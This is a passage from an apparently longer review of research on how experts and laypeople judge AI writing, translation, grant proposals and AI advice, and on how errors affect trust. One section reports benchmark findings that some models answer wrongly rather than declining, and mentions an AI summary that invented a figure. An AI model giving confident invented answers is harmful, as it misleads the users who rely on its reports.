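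On one view, trained readers perceive real qualities that other people miss. David Hume illustrated this in his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste* with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel, and one detects leather, the other iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom. A trained reader may similarly notice a stale image, or a narrator explaining what the dialogue has already shown. On this view, a person overrates a text if they would lower their rating after noticing what they had missed.

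On the other view, trained readers apply a different standard, learned in seminars and workshops, that has no authority over ordinary readers. Someone who wants a clear, moving page and gets one is right, for their own purposes, to rate it highly, so the two groups can disagree without either overrating the writing.

### A blind contest

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had experts and non-experts judge the same passages. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each passage, the writers received 20 extracts from the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of the content. The researchers gave the same instructions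 to three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). This produced 150 pairs of passages, one human and one AI in each.

In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned 30 versions of GPT-4o, training each further on the books of one living author but leaving out the passage it would have to imitate. They paired the results with the human passages, which gave another 90 pairs.

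The 28 writers then judged passages as trained readers, but never their own work. The general readers were 516 college-educated people recruited online in Britain and the United States. Nobody was told which passages came from AI. In some comparisons readers chose the better-written passage, and in others they saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it in style.

| Comparison | Trained readers: odds ratio (share choosing AI) | General readers: odds ratio (share choosing AI) |
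|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted AI | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Quality, fine-tuned AI | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Style, prompted AI | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Style, fine-tuned AI | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

An odds ratio of 1 means readers had no preference, below 1 means they preferred the human passages, and above 1 means they preferred AI. In the first row, trained readers chose AI 27% of the time, so the odds of choosing AI were 27 to 73, or 0.37, and the odds of choosing the human passage were 73 to 27, or 2.7. Dividing 0.37 by 2.7 gives about 0.14, which differs slightly from the published 0.13 because the published figure averages the three models differently.

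Trained readers in a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues clearly preferred human writing, picking the human passage about two and a half times as often as the AI one. The study describes this as a six- to eightfold preference because it uses odds ratios, which make preferences between two passages look stronger than they are, since every vote for one is also a vote lost by the other. General readers in the study leaned towards the AI passages on quality. In a 2026 *New York Times* quiz, 54% of more than 86,000 readers also preferred the AI passages.

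The trained readers also agreed with each other far more. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the proportion of cases in which two readers of the same pair agree, and Pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when readers agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for the quality of the prompted passages was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. If chance agreement is 50%, two trained readers would agree on about 70% of the pairs and two general readers on about 54%.

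High agreement among the trained readers shows that they share a standard, but not that the standard is right, since people who attended similar programmes may have learned the same conventions. Agreement among general readers may be low because they have firm tastes that differ from person to person, or because they were close to guessing. Asking each of them to judge the same pairs twice would help distinguish these explanations, because a person with firm tastes would usually choose the same passage again.

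*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) seems to report the same experiment as the 2025 paper. It describes 28 expert judges and 131 lay judges, as did the first version of the 2025 paper, before the general group was enlarged to 516. The agreement figures also match, and at least one reader's written comment appears word for word in both. In the later paper, experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases, compared with 73% in the earlier one, but the higher figure counts the majority verdict of three experts on each pair. If three experts each independently preferred the human writing 73% of the time, the majority would prefer it about 82% of the time. The two papers should therefore count as one piece of evidence.

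### What the reversal rules out

After GPT-4o was fine-tuned, the share of trained readers who chose its passage for quality rose from 19% to 58%. Most now preferred it to their own colleagues' work, which counts against both a simple dislike of AI writing and simple loyalty to their profession. General harshness can't explain their earlier preference for human writing, since it wouldn't affect a choice between two passages.

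The two conditions were not perfectly matched. Fine-tuning covered 30 of the 50 authors, and the researchers had GPT-4o correct grammar and awkward wording in the fine-tuned output. These differences may explain part of the shift, but probably not all of it.

Fine-tuning switched the trained readers' preference to AI, and the general readers moved towards AI as well. With 131 general readers, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups after fine-tuning, but when they had 516, they found that general readers still favoured AI more strongly than trained readers did on both quality and style.

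Although the rating was blind, the trained readers may have recognised the prompted AI passages and rejected them for that reason. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five people who often used AI for writing judged whether 300 articles came from a person or an AI, and their majority vote was wrong only once. They relied on signs such as overused words ("vibrant", "crucial") and formulaic structure. Four people with little such experience labelled 57% of AI articles as AI, but also about 52% of human ones, so they were barely better than chance.

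Those five were experienced in using AI, which is different from having literary training. Some of the MFA writers evidently expected to recognise AI text too. In interviews after the experiment, several were shocked to learn that they had chosen AI passages, and one said "you want to always be picking the person". Such remarks suggest that suspicions about the source could have affected their choices.

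Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for a link between recognisable AI style and the readers' choices, using Pangram, a program that estimates whether a text is AI-generated. It flagged 97% of the prompted AI passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted pairs, trained readers tended to reject passages with high scores. However, nearly all human passages scored close to 0 and nearly all prompted AI passages close to 1, so this pattern mostly reflects the readers' preference for human writing. The density of clichés is more informative. It statistically accounted for about 16% of the link between Pangram's scores and the trained readers' choices.

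The trained readers may have disliked the clichés themselves, or what the clichés suggested about the source. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) leaves the same ambiguity. Its 19 annotators, all experienced with AI text, identified the source correctly 87.6% of the time on average across nine languages. Their preferences were evenly split between human and AI text, but they leaned strongly towards AI when they couldn't tell where a text came from. They may have been prejudiced against text they recognised as AI, or the AI text that was hard to recognise may have been better written.

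### What each group looks for

The readers' written reasons offer some support for both views. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that lay judges praised passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. Experts wrote more, quoted more often, and discussed narrative voice, imagery and what a passage left unsaid. They often picked out the same details independently. Two criticised an imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much, and both contrasted it with the other passage's line about not knowing what yogurt was. This agreement makes it easier to believe that experts are perceiving something in the text.

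Other disagreements look more like differences in taste. One lay judge complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for very long sentences. The complaint is a good reason to say the passage is unpleasant to read, but not to say it doesn't sound like Wallace.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that lay and expert readers value different things. They reanalysed five sets of blind ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and changes in mood, and built a separate statistical model of each reader's preferences. They then grouped readers by which features best predicted their choices, without using any information about the readers' backgrounds. Sentence structure and readability mattered more in a group of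 mostly lay readers, while variety of themes, rhythm and emotional tone mattered more in a group of mostly critics and writers.

However, the lay readers and the critics read different stories. In one dataset, business students compared film synopses by ordinary writers with synopses by a small AI model, and favoured the AI in about 58% of comparisons. In another, critics and professional writers compared stories from *The New Yorker* with AI stories, and favoured the AI in about 2%. The features that predict a reader's choices depend partly on the texts being compared, so the two groups' choices may differ because of the reading material as well as taste. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both groups the same passages.

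Experts do not always share a standard. In *Beyond Turing Test* (2024), a study of financial analysis, amateurs gave higher scores to GPT-4's text, while experts gave higher scores to text by human analysts. But even the experts agreed poorly with each other on the subjective measures. The MFA readers' agreement may come partly from their similar training. Some of them worried about this. One said MFA programmes push students to write in a very specific way, and another compared the programmes' homogenising effect to that of AI.

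Whether to use ratings from general or trained readers depends on the purpose of the rating, and one group's ratings can't replace the other's. A publisher estimating how many people will enjoy a book has good reason to ask general readers, and their preference for AI passages is then evidence about the market. A literary prize is partly meant to reward qualities that most readers would not notice, so its organisers have reason to ask trained readers.

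### What happened in machine translation

Translation leaves less room for taste, because anyone who reads both languages can check the result against the original. In 2018 Microsoft researchers reported that their system had matched human quality in translating Chinese news into English. They based this on ratings from bilingual crowd workers, who judged one sentence at a time.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had professional translators compare human and machine translations. The translators had no significant preference when they judged accuracy sentence by sentence, but they preferred the human versions when they saw whole documents. Some errors appear only across sentences, such as when a system translates the same name two different ways. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found that professional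 translators saw a wider gap between human and machine translation than non-professionals did, and agreed with each other more. Toral and colleagues also found that much of the "Chinese" test material had been translated from English, which made it easier for the machine to translate.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, tested this on a larger scale with leading systems from 2020. Professional translators who could see the whole document marked each error and recorded its type and severity. They rated human translations clearly above machine ones and ranked the systems quite differently from crowd workers. Some automatic measures matched the professionals' judgments more closely than the crowd workers' ratings did.

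Translation systems have improved greatly since then, so these results are weak evidence of how good current ones are, but the methods have lasted. In 2024, WMT, the field's main annual competition, adopted a simpler form of error marking, in which raters highlight the faulty parts of a translation and then give it an overall score. The organisers' report on that year's results was subtitled *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*.

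This history favours the view that experts perceive more, since many of the errors could be confirmed against the original text. It also shows that expertise is not enough when raters see too little of the work, because similar professionals reached different verdicts when they judged sentences than when they judged documents. The same concern applies to the literary experiment, where no passage was longer than 450 words. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that such short passages may not reflect plot, character development or structure, so the trained readers' preference for fine-tuned AI may not extend to whole novels.

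### Pointing out the flaws

Showing general readers what the trained readers noticed could test the two views. If trained readers perceive more, general readers who learn to spot stale images and needless explanation should come to share the trained readers' preferences, and keep them when judging new passages without help. If the groups hold different standards, general readers may see what the trained readers mean and still prefer the AI passage.

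Such a test would have to separate learning from deference, since people may change their answer just because an expert disagrees. Researchers could give a second group equally confident comments in favour of the AI passage. If both sets of comments persuade readers equally, the readers are probably deferring. The ratings would also have to be blind.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether training changes how people judge the quality of AI writing. The nearest is *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), which tested whether training helps people tell AI text from human text. Of three kinds of training, only showing people examples significantly improved their overall accuracy. Accuracy rose by about 9 percentage points for stories, 6 for recipes and 2 for news, but none of these gains was significant on its own. Agreement between raters stayed low. Identifying the source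 is also a different task from judging quality, since someone could learn to recognise AI writing and still enjoy it.

In interviews, the MFA writers reconsidered AI passages that they had preferred, which was close to the test in reverse. One concluded that they had been looking mainly for readability and might have "gone for the easier" passage over the more unusual one. This writer seems to have decided that they had overrated the text by their own standard, but they may instead have changed their mind because they didn't want to have picked AI writing. The interviewer had told them that the passage came from an AI and had not pointed out any flaw in it.

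## Whether specialists are as harsh on human work, and why

If specialists also give human work in their own field lower scores than outside raters do, their harshness towards AI may have little to do with AI. Research funding is the best test of this, because scientists score some proposals that are close to their own work and others that are further from it.

### Harsher scores close to home

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) built an experiment into a real funding competition at an American medical school. The competition drew 150 short proposals for research on diseases of the endocrine system, which produces hormones. The 142 evaluators were accomplished researchers at the school, about a third of whom had published on such diseases. Each scored about 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, for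 a total of 2,130 evaluations. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

A librarian tagged every proposal with terms from a standard medical vocabulary, and the researchers measured closeness by comparing these with the terms attached to each evaluator's own papers. The most distant evaluators scored proposals 1.10 points higher than the closest ones. The difference was still 0.86 points when the researchers compared only scores given by the same evaluator.

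That second comparison gives the study a crossed design that research on AI lacks, though its evaluators were all medical researchers, not laypeople. Personal severity can't explain the result, because it would lower all of an evaluator's scores alike. Proposals were also assigned at random, so specialists didn't simply get worse ones. But there was no known true quality to compare the scores with, so the evaluators closer to a proposal's topic may have been too harsh, or the more distant ones too lenient.

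Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, found that reviewers with more expertise also tended to judge human work more harshly. They analysed 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications, for which reviewers rated their own expertise and knew who had applied. The least expert reviewers gave scores 0.84 points better than the most expert did, on a five-point scale.

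This is only a partial replication. The organisation that ran the reviews chose reviewers for their expertise rather than at random. On a scale where 1 means the reviewer's own specific area and 5 means an unrelated discipline, 90% of reviewers rated themselves 1 or 2, so the 0.84 depends on a few reviewers at the far end. Most reviewers assessed only one application, so the comparison is largely between different people, and those who call themselves experts may be stricter by temperament.

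Astronomy gives weaker support. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022) covers a round in which astronomers ranked sets of ten anonymised proposals for ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile. Ranking removes differences in severity between reviewers, because everyone has to use each rank once. Reviewers gave better-than-average ranks to 799 proposals near but outside their declared expertise. However, they were also kinder to proposals on topics they knew when these fell outside their main category, which is hard to explain by ignorance of the flaws. Both patterns came mostly from one category of astronomy, so they may not be general. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020), a smaller study of telescope proposals, found at most a marginal difference between experts and reviewers with little knowledge of the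 subject.

### Kinder scores close to home

By contrast, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that biomedical grant reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health were both better informed about projects in their own area and biased in favour of them.

Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had recently cited the applicant's work. NIH committees have permanent and temporary members, and the permanent ones have more influence. Li therefore compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent ones. In a 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li found that each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%.

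Li checked the committees' judgement against citations to papers that applicants published on the proposed work, whether or not they won the grant. Committees with close reviewers were better at telling strong applications from weak ones. Excluding those reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). So among the NIH's specialists, better discernment went with more leniency, not with the greater severity described in the everyday report about AI.

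Several features of the NIH study could explain its opposite result. Its reviewers knew the applicants' names, so they could reward a good track record or a friend. Li had only the committee's final score, which one enthusiastic specialist can sway. People tend to cite work they respect, so citation measures a reviewer's regard for the applicant as well as how close their topics are.

In *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) analysed 16,636 scores that individual reviewers at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder, gave before their committees met. Like Boudreau and colleagues, they measured closeness by comparing the content of the proposal with the reviewer's publications, but they found that specialists were slightly more favourable, with an average of 2.85 against 3.01 on a five-step scale where 1 is best. Specialists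 can therefore be more favourable even without a committee discussion or a citation-based measure of closeness.

| Study | Names visible | Whose score | Measure of closeness | Close reviewers' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | No | Individual | Shared keywords | Lower |
| Gallo and colleagues | Yes | Individual | Self-rating | Lower |
| Franzoni and colleagues | Yes | Individual | Similar text | Slightly higher |
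| Li | Yes | Committee | Reviewer had cited applicant | Higher |

Blinding is the obvious remaining explanation, but it can't be the whole one, because Gallo's reviewers also knew the applicants' names and were harsher. They were less harsh when the reviewer or the applicant was senior, which would make sense if reputation softened their judgement. How proposals were assigned may matter too. Only Boudreau and colleagues assigned them at random, so their study is the best evidence on how specialists judge content alone.

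AI output has no author whose reputation or friendship could soften a specialist's judgement, so the blinded result is probably the better guide to how specialists would judge it. A specialist who is generous with a colleague's draft and strict with a chatbot's may be favouring the colleague without being biased against AI.

### Four explanations and what they predict

Specialists might mark AI work in their own field harshly because they see more flaws, because they hold it to higher standards, because it threatens their professional status, or because they distrust algorithms. The table shows what each explanation alone would predict for in-field raters compared with outside raters.

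| Explanation | Blind rating | Effect of the label "AI" | Which work scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| More flaws seen | Lower scores for human and AI work | None | Flawed work only |
| Higher standards | Lower scores for human and AI work | None | Sound and flawed work |
| Defence of status | No difference | Lower scores in the rater's own field | Sound and flawed work, perhaps sound work most |
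| Distrust of algorithms | No difference | Lower scores in every field | Sound and flawed work |

Researchers can use blind rating to separate flaw-finding and high standards from defence of status and distrust of algorithms, provided that raters can't recognise AI work by its style. To separate flaw-finding from high standards, they also need reference answers. Blind rating can't separate defence of status from distrust of algorithms, because neither operates when the source is hidden. Researchers would have to vary the source label and have the same people rate work inside and outside their field.

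#### More flaws seen

Boudreau and colleagues favour the first explanation. They argue that specialists notice more of a proposal's strengths and weaknesses, and that this lowers their scores only if others miss mostly weaknesses. That is plausible for research proposals, because applicants emphasise the merits and leave readers to find problems of feasibility. It is also plausible for chatbot answers, because anyone can see that an answer is clear and thorough, but recognising a wrong dose takes knowledge.

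The researchers' own evidence that specialists judged better is indirect. Ranking the proposals by the closest evaluator's score, instead of the average of all evaluators, moved each proposal by about 32 places out of 150. Much of that shift is noise from relying on one person's score. But when the researchers statistically removed some of the noise from the specialists' scores, the two rankings differed more among the best proposals. This suggests that specialists were responding to something the wider group missed, though it could have been a prejudice that specialists share.

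Franzoni and colleagues had better evidence, because they followed funded projects for at least five years. Specialists' scores predicted later publications and citations, while the scores of reviewers without that expertise did not. At least in this setting, specialists' criticism was more trustworthy than their praise. Their low scores were generally accurate, and their large errors were high scores for projects that later disappointed.

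For these results, staff had matched reviewers to proposals, so specialists may have received projects whose success was easier to predict. Franzoni (2025) registered a trial, *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, that is designed to address this problem by randomly assigning biomedical scientists a proposal close to their expertise or far from it. The scientists predict the project's impact, and the trial compares their predictions with what happened.

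Hand-picked specialists disagreed more about grant applications than other reviewers did, according to *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026). The study was a registered report, so a journal approved its questions and methods before the analysis. The researchers could analyse 89,284 of the 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. On a scale from 1 to 7, a typical score lay 0.57 points from the average for the same application. Specialists' scores lay about 0.09 points further away, a difference of roughly 15%. The researchers had expected specialists to agree more, as they should if expertise revealed the same flaws to everyone who had it.

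The study measured disagreement, not severity, so the specialists may have been harsher, kinder or neither. Funders may also have sent them the most complex applications, which could explain some of the disagreement. Still, Gallo and colleagues also found that pairs of more expert reviewers agreed no more often than other pairs on which applications deserved funding. Specialists who review funding applications seem to notice different problems from one another, or to disagree about how much a problem matters. In creative writing and translation, however, professionals agreed with each other more than other raters did. One specialist's harsh verdict on an AI system is therefore weaker evidence in some fields than in others.

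#### Higher standards

Specialists may see the same flaws as outside raters but take off more points for them. The asthma specialists seem to have done this, since they marked the same chatbot answers more generously from a layperson's point of view. As AI systems improve, specialists may also concentrate on the flaws that remain.

The ALMA reviewers fit this explanation better than the first one. They had declared expertise in some of the topics outside their main category, yet they were kinder to those proposals. Perhaps astronomers know the minor weaknesses of their main area so well that work there seems routine. The Norwegian results count against a simple version of this explanation, in which all specialists apply the same stricter standard. That would lower their scores without increasing disagreement, whereas specialists with strict but different standards would disagree more.

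Grant scores alone can't show how much of the harshness comes from higher standards. Where reference answers exist, researchers can check whether in-field raters also give low marks to correct work. In the second X-ray experiment, the radiologists who saw only correct advice rated it slightly higher than other physicians did, which is the opposite of what higher standards would produce.

#### Defence of professional status

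AI that does a specialist's work well could reduce demand for that specialist or respect for their training, which gives the specialist a motive to find fault with it. A translator has this motive when judging an AI translation but not when judging AI tax advice, so status threat could make raters harsh only in their own field. If it does, specialists should be most unfair when the AI does well, because good AI work threatens them more than bad AI work.

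The nearest equivalent in research funding is rivalry, since a scientist may mark down a proposal that competes with their own work. Boudreau and colleagues found little sign of this. Scores fell steadily as proposals came closer to the evaluator's own area of expertise, with no sudden drop for direct competitors, and nearly all evaluators showed this tendency to some degree. Senior and junior evaluators did not differ significantly. Close proposals that were also highly novel, and so perhaps the most threatening, did not receive a significant extra penalty.

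These tests are weaker than they seem. Rivalry could grow steadily with closeness too. The estimate for close and novel proposals was also very imprecise, with a standard error of 1.06 points, about as large as the whole effect of closeness. Losing a grant to a colleague is also a different threat from losing an occupation to a machine, so we could infer little about the second from the absence of the first.

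Blind studies cannot show whether specialists judge work more harshly because they know an AI made it. The creative writers who came to prefer fine-tuned AI passages did not know an AI had written them, and might have chosen differently if they had. A direct test would give specialists identical work, inside and outside their field, labelled as coming from either an AI or a colleague. It would also randomly vary how threatening the AI seems, for instance by telling some specialists that employers plan to replace people in their job with it. If specialists are defending their status, the threat should lower their scores for work labelled as AI in their own field and leave their other scores unchanged.

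#### Distrust of algorithms

Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for a tendency to discount advice because it comes from an algorithm. In a series of experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the reverse among laypeople, who followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This held when they estimated quantities from an image and forecast the popularity of songs.

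Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than laypeople did. They worked in national security, according to the research company NSI's summary of a talk by Logg. Better discernment can't explain their caution, because relying less on the advice made their forecasts less accurate.

But the comparison doesn't show that the professionals distrusted algorithms in particular. Experienced forecasters may discount advice from anyone, because they trust their own judgement more. Even laypeople's preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was their own estimate instead of another person's. The gap between professionals and laypeople may also come as much from laypeople's enthusiasm for algorithms as from professionals' doubts. If laypeople give AI extra credit for being a machine, neutral specialists will look harsh by comparison.

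The experiments by Logg and colleagues studied how people follow numerical advice, which is different from rating it. The X-ray experiments are better evidence about ratings, and there an AI label lowered radiologists' ratings in the first experiment but not in the second. Either way, general distrust of algorithms would lower a specialist's scores for AI work in every field. It could explain why specialists are harsher than laypeople, but not why the same person is harsher inside their own field than outside it.

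### How much an ordinary expertise effect could explain

In the study of GPT-4's answers about the kneecap joint, specialists scored the answers 6 points lower than the other raters did on a scale from 4 to 40, a gap of about 17% of the range. In the competition that Boudreau and colleagues studied, evaluators who worked on the disease and were closest to a proposal's subject scored it about 1.5 points lower than those who did not work on the disease and were furthest from the subject, a gap of about 16% of the range. An expertise effect as large as the one found for human work could account for nearly all of the gap in the kneecap study, without any hostility to AI.

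The match is partly luck. The 1.5 points are the difference between the two extremes among medical researchers, while the kneecap study compared four specialists with a mixed group of doctors and laypeople. Nobody knows whether the effect keeps growing beyond the distances that Boudreau and colleagues tested. Still, the figures show that a gap of this size is not evidence of a special attitude to AI. The effect of an AI label on in-field raters looks small by comparison. In the first X-ray experiment, the label lowered radiologists' ratings more than other physicians' ratings, but only by about 5% of the range, and even that difference could be chance.

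Specialists notice errors that outsiders miss, and this difference could be larger for AI work than for human work. People who don't understand their subject often write about it badly, which warns readers who can't check the content. A language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right, so outside raters don't get that warning, while specialists still catch the error. Specialists would then seem especially hard on AI even if they treated every error alike. Researchers could test this by planting the same errors in human and AI answers and having both groups rate them blind.

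Flaw-finding can also explain why specialists were kinder in some cases. Specialists who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's answers to the German medical questions more highly than patients did. If most of the answers were sound, people who could check them had more reason to approve. Higher standards would have led specialists to give lower ratings than patients, and neither status defence nor distrust of algorithms would produce any difference in a blind rating.

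## Whether errors seen in one field lower trust in others

Crichton's charge of amnesia is fair only if errors in one field are a good reason to trust the same source less in another. The strength of that reason depends on how closely the source's quality in the two fields is correlated.

### How much trust should fall

Suppose a chemist expects an AI system to be right 90% of the time in both chemistry and history, then tests it at length on chemistry and measures 70%. The chemist's best estimate for history is now

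new estimate = old estimate + r × (measured accuracy − old estimate)

where r is the correlation between accuracy in the two fields, across all the systems that this one might turn out to resemble. The formula assumes that the chemist was equally uncertain about both fields. If r is 0.5, the new estimate is 90 + 0.5 × (70 − 90), or 80%. If r is 1, it falls to 70%, and if r is zero, it stays at 90%. So a chemist who goes on expecting 90% in history is 10 points too trusting when r is 0.5, but has made no mistake if the two fields are unrelated.

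Few people test a chatbot at length. Suppose the chemist initially expects 90% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 10 points, then asks only ten questions and gets seven right answers. Seven out of ten could be bad luck, so the chemist should now expect about 79% in chemistry and, with r at 0.5, about 84% in history. If the ten questions were harder than the ones the chemist would ask about history, the estimate for history should fall even less. Errors that someone already expected are no reason to lower trust, since a system that is right 90% of the time gets one answer in ten wrong. About half the participants in the hallucination survey said that hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, and some of them may have expected those errors.

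There is little evidence on the size of r. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 language models on 6,000 difficult factual questions from six domains, without web access. A model gained a point for a right answer, lost one for a wrong answer and got nothing for declining. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science. A smaller model, Grok 4 Fast, came seventh in science but sixteenth overall. Success in one field is therefore an imperfect guide to success in another. The paper doesn't report a correlation, and we can't infer r from the changes of leader, because closely matched models can swap places even when r is high.

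The correlation also depends on which models are compared. In a group ranging from small free models to the best commercial ones, the weak models are probably weak at everything, which makes the correlation high. It is probably lower among a few leading models of similar strength. Errors in one field should therefore lower a user's trust in other fields more when the user has no idea how good the chatbot is than when they know it is one of the best.

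How far an error should lower trust in other fields may also depend on the kind of error. In the tests by Jackson and colleagues, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly. Of the questions it did not get right, GPT-5 answered 81% wrongly instead of declining or giving a partial answer, compared with 64% for Grok 4. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% of the questions right, but it answered just 26% of the rest wrongly. A gap in a model's knowledge of polymers is little evidence about its knowledge of history, whereas a habit of guessing could affect every subject. An invented figure, like the 27% in the summary of Illingworth's paper, may therefore be a stronger reason than an outdated fact to distrust a model in other fields. This is an inference, because the published rates cover all six domains together and don't show whether each model guesses equally often in all of them.

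### How people generalise from AI's successes and failures

After one system makes a mistake, people sometimes expect mistakes from a different system too. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 experiments with 3,724 participants on mistakes in public services. In one, participants read a news story in which either an algorithm or a person in Arkansas had cut a disabled woman's hours of home care. They then rated how likely a different algorithm or person, respectively, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the other algorithm 5.32 and the other person 4.84. People who worked or had trained in technology showed a similar gap when they read about false accusations of fraud (5.30 against 4.78). In another experiment, participants' scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge did not change the effect.

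Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to people seeing algorithms as all alike. The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants that the algorithms had little in common. Because everyone in these experiments read about a failure, the gap might instead reflect a low opinion of algorithms that participants already held, but that would not easily explain why the effect disappeared.

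The effects of these failures carried over between different systems doing the same job, while the amnesia claim is about one source on different subjects. Distrust should carry over more easily when people use the same chatbot for both subjects, but the change of subject gives them a reason to judge it afresh.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people carry judgments of a language model from one subject to another. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw its response to another question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 sets, covering subjects from law to mathematics. In a pilot that paired questions at random, most estimates did not change, so the researchers had to search for pairs that would change them. They collected 18,972 responses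 this way.

The pilot results resemble the behaviour Crichton described. However, one answer is weak evidence of a model's reliability in a distant subject, and participants were judging an unnamed, hypothetical model. They might have reacted differently to a long run of errors from a chatbot they used every day.

People can also generalise too much from success. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can do only arithmetic, and a stronger one that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who sees the stronger model handle multivariable calculus may give it all their mathematics, and get more errors than a user who trusts the weaker model only with arithmetic. The researchers used their data on how people generalise to estimate which questions people would give to real models. When mistakes had serious consequences, larger models such as GPT-4 could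 do worse than smaller ones, because short interactions had made people overconfident in them.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it. In the formula, they assumed too large an r, which points away from amnesia. This is compatible with the pilot, since someone may believe that an AI system's abilities are correlated and still not revise an estimate after a single answer.

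How hard the task looks may also matter. In lab experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), people judged AI by what humans find difficult. They concluded too much from its failures on tasks that are easy for people and from its successes on tasks that are hard for them. Style had a similar effect in a field experiment on an AI that gave parenting advice, where, among equally uninformative answers, users drew strong conclusions from the less human-like ones.

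This habit could make experts harsh inside their field and lenient outside it, even if they never forget the errors they saw. A chemist finds basic chemistry easy, so a mistake in it looks damning, while a fluent history essay looks impressive because the chemist would find a good one hard to write. The chemist could then lower their opinion of the system's chemistry and raise their opinion of its history, even if the two were equally good. So far this is only a prediction about specialists.

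### Trust in an adviser that keeps being wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how repeated errors affect trust. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the adviser always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

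The table shows how often participants ended the fifth conversation on the adviser's side.

| Participant's own answer to the fifth question | Told the correct answers? | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Least confident | No | 90% | 89% |
| Most confident, and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Most confident, and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

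Participants who learned the correct answers trusted the bad adviser less, though still too much. After four errors in four conversations, they sided with it 61% of the time when unsure of their own answer, yet rated its reliability only 2.5 out of 7. Similarly, radiologists in the X-ray experiments gave AI advice lower ratings but followed it just as often.

Participants who never learned the correct answers trusted both advisers about equally, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. This is weak evidence of amnesia because those participants had very little to remember. The researchers chose the first four questions so that each participant had confidently answered two correctly and two incorrectly. The good adviser agreed with the correct answers and disputed the incorrect ones, while the bad adviser did the opposite, so both agreed with the participant twice and disagreed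 twice. Without the correct answers, participants could tell the advisers apart only by the quality of their arguments.

In the third experiment, participants without feedback noticed some difference between the arguments for true and false answers. When the adviser disagreed with them during the first four conversations, they accepted a true answer 81% of the time and a false one 48% of the time. But those who had resisted false answers were no more sceptical in the fifth conversation, which is the closest any of these results comes to Gell-Mann amnesia. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

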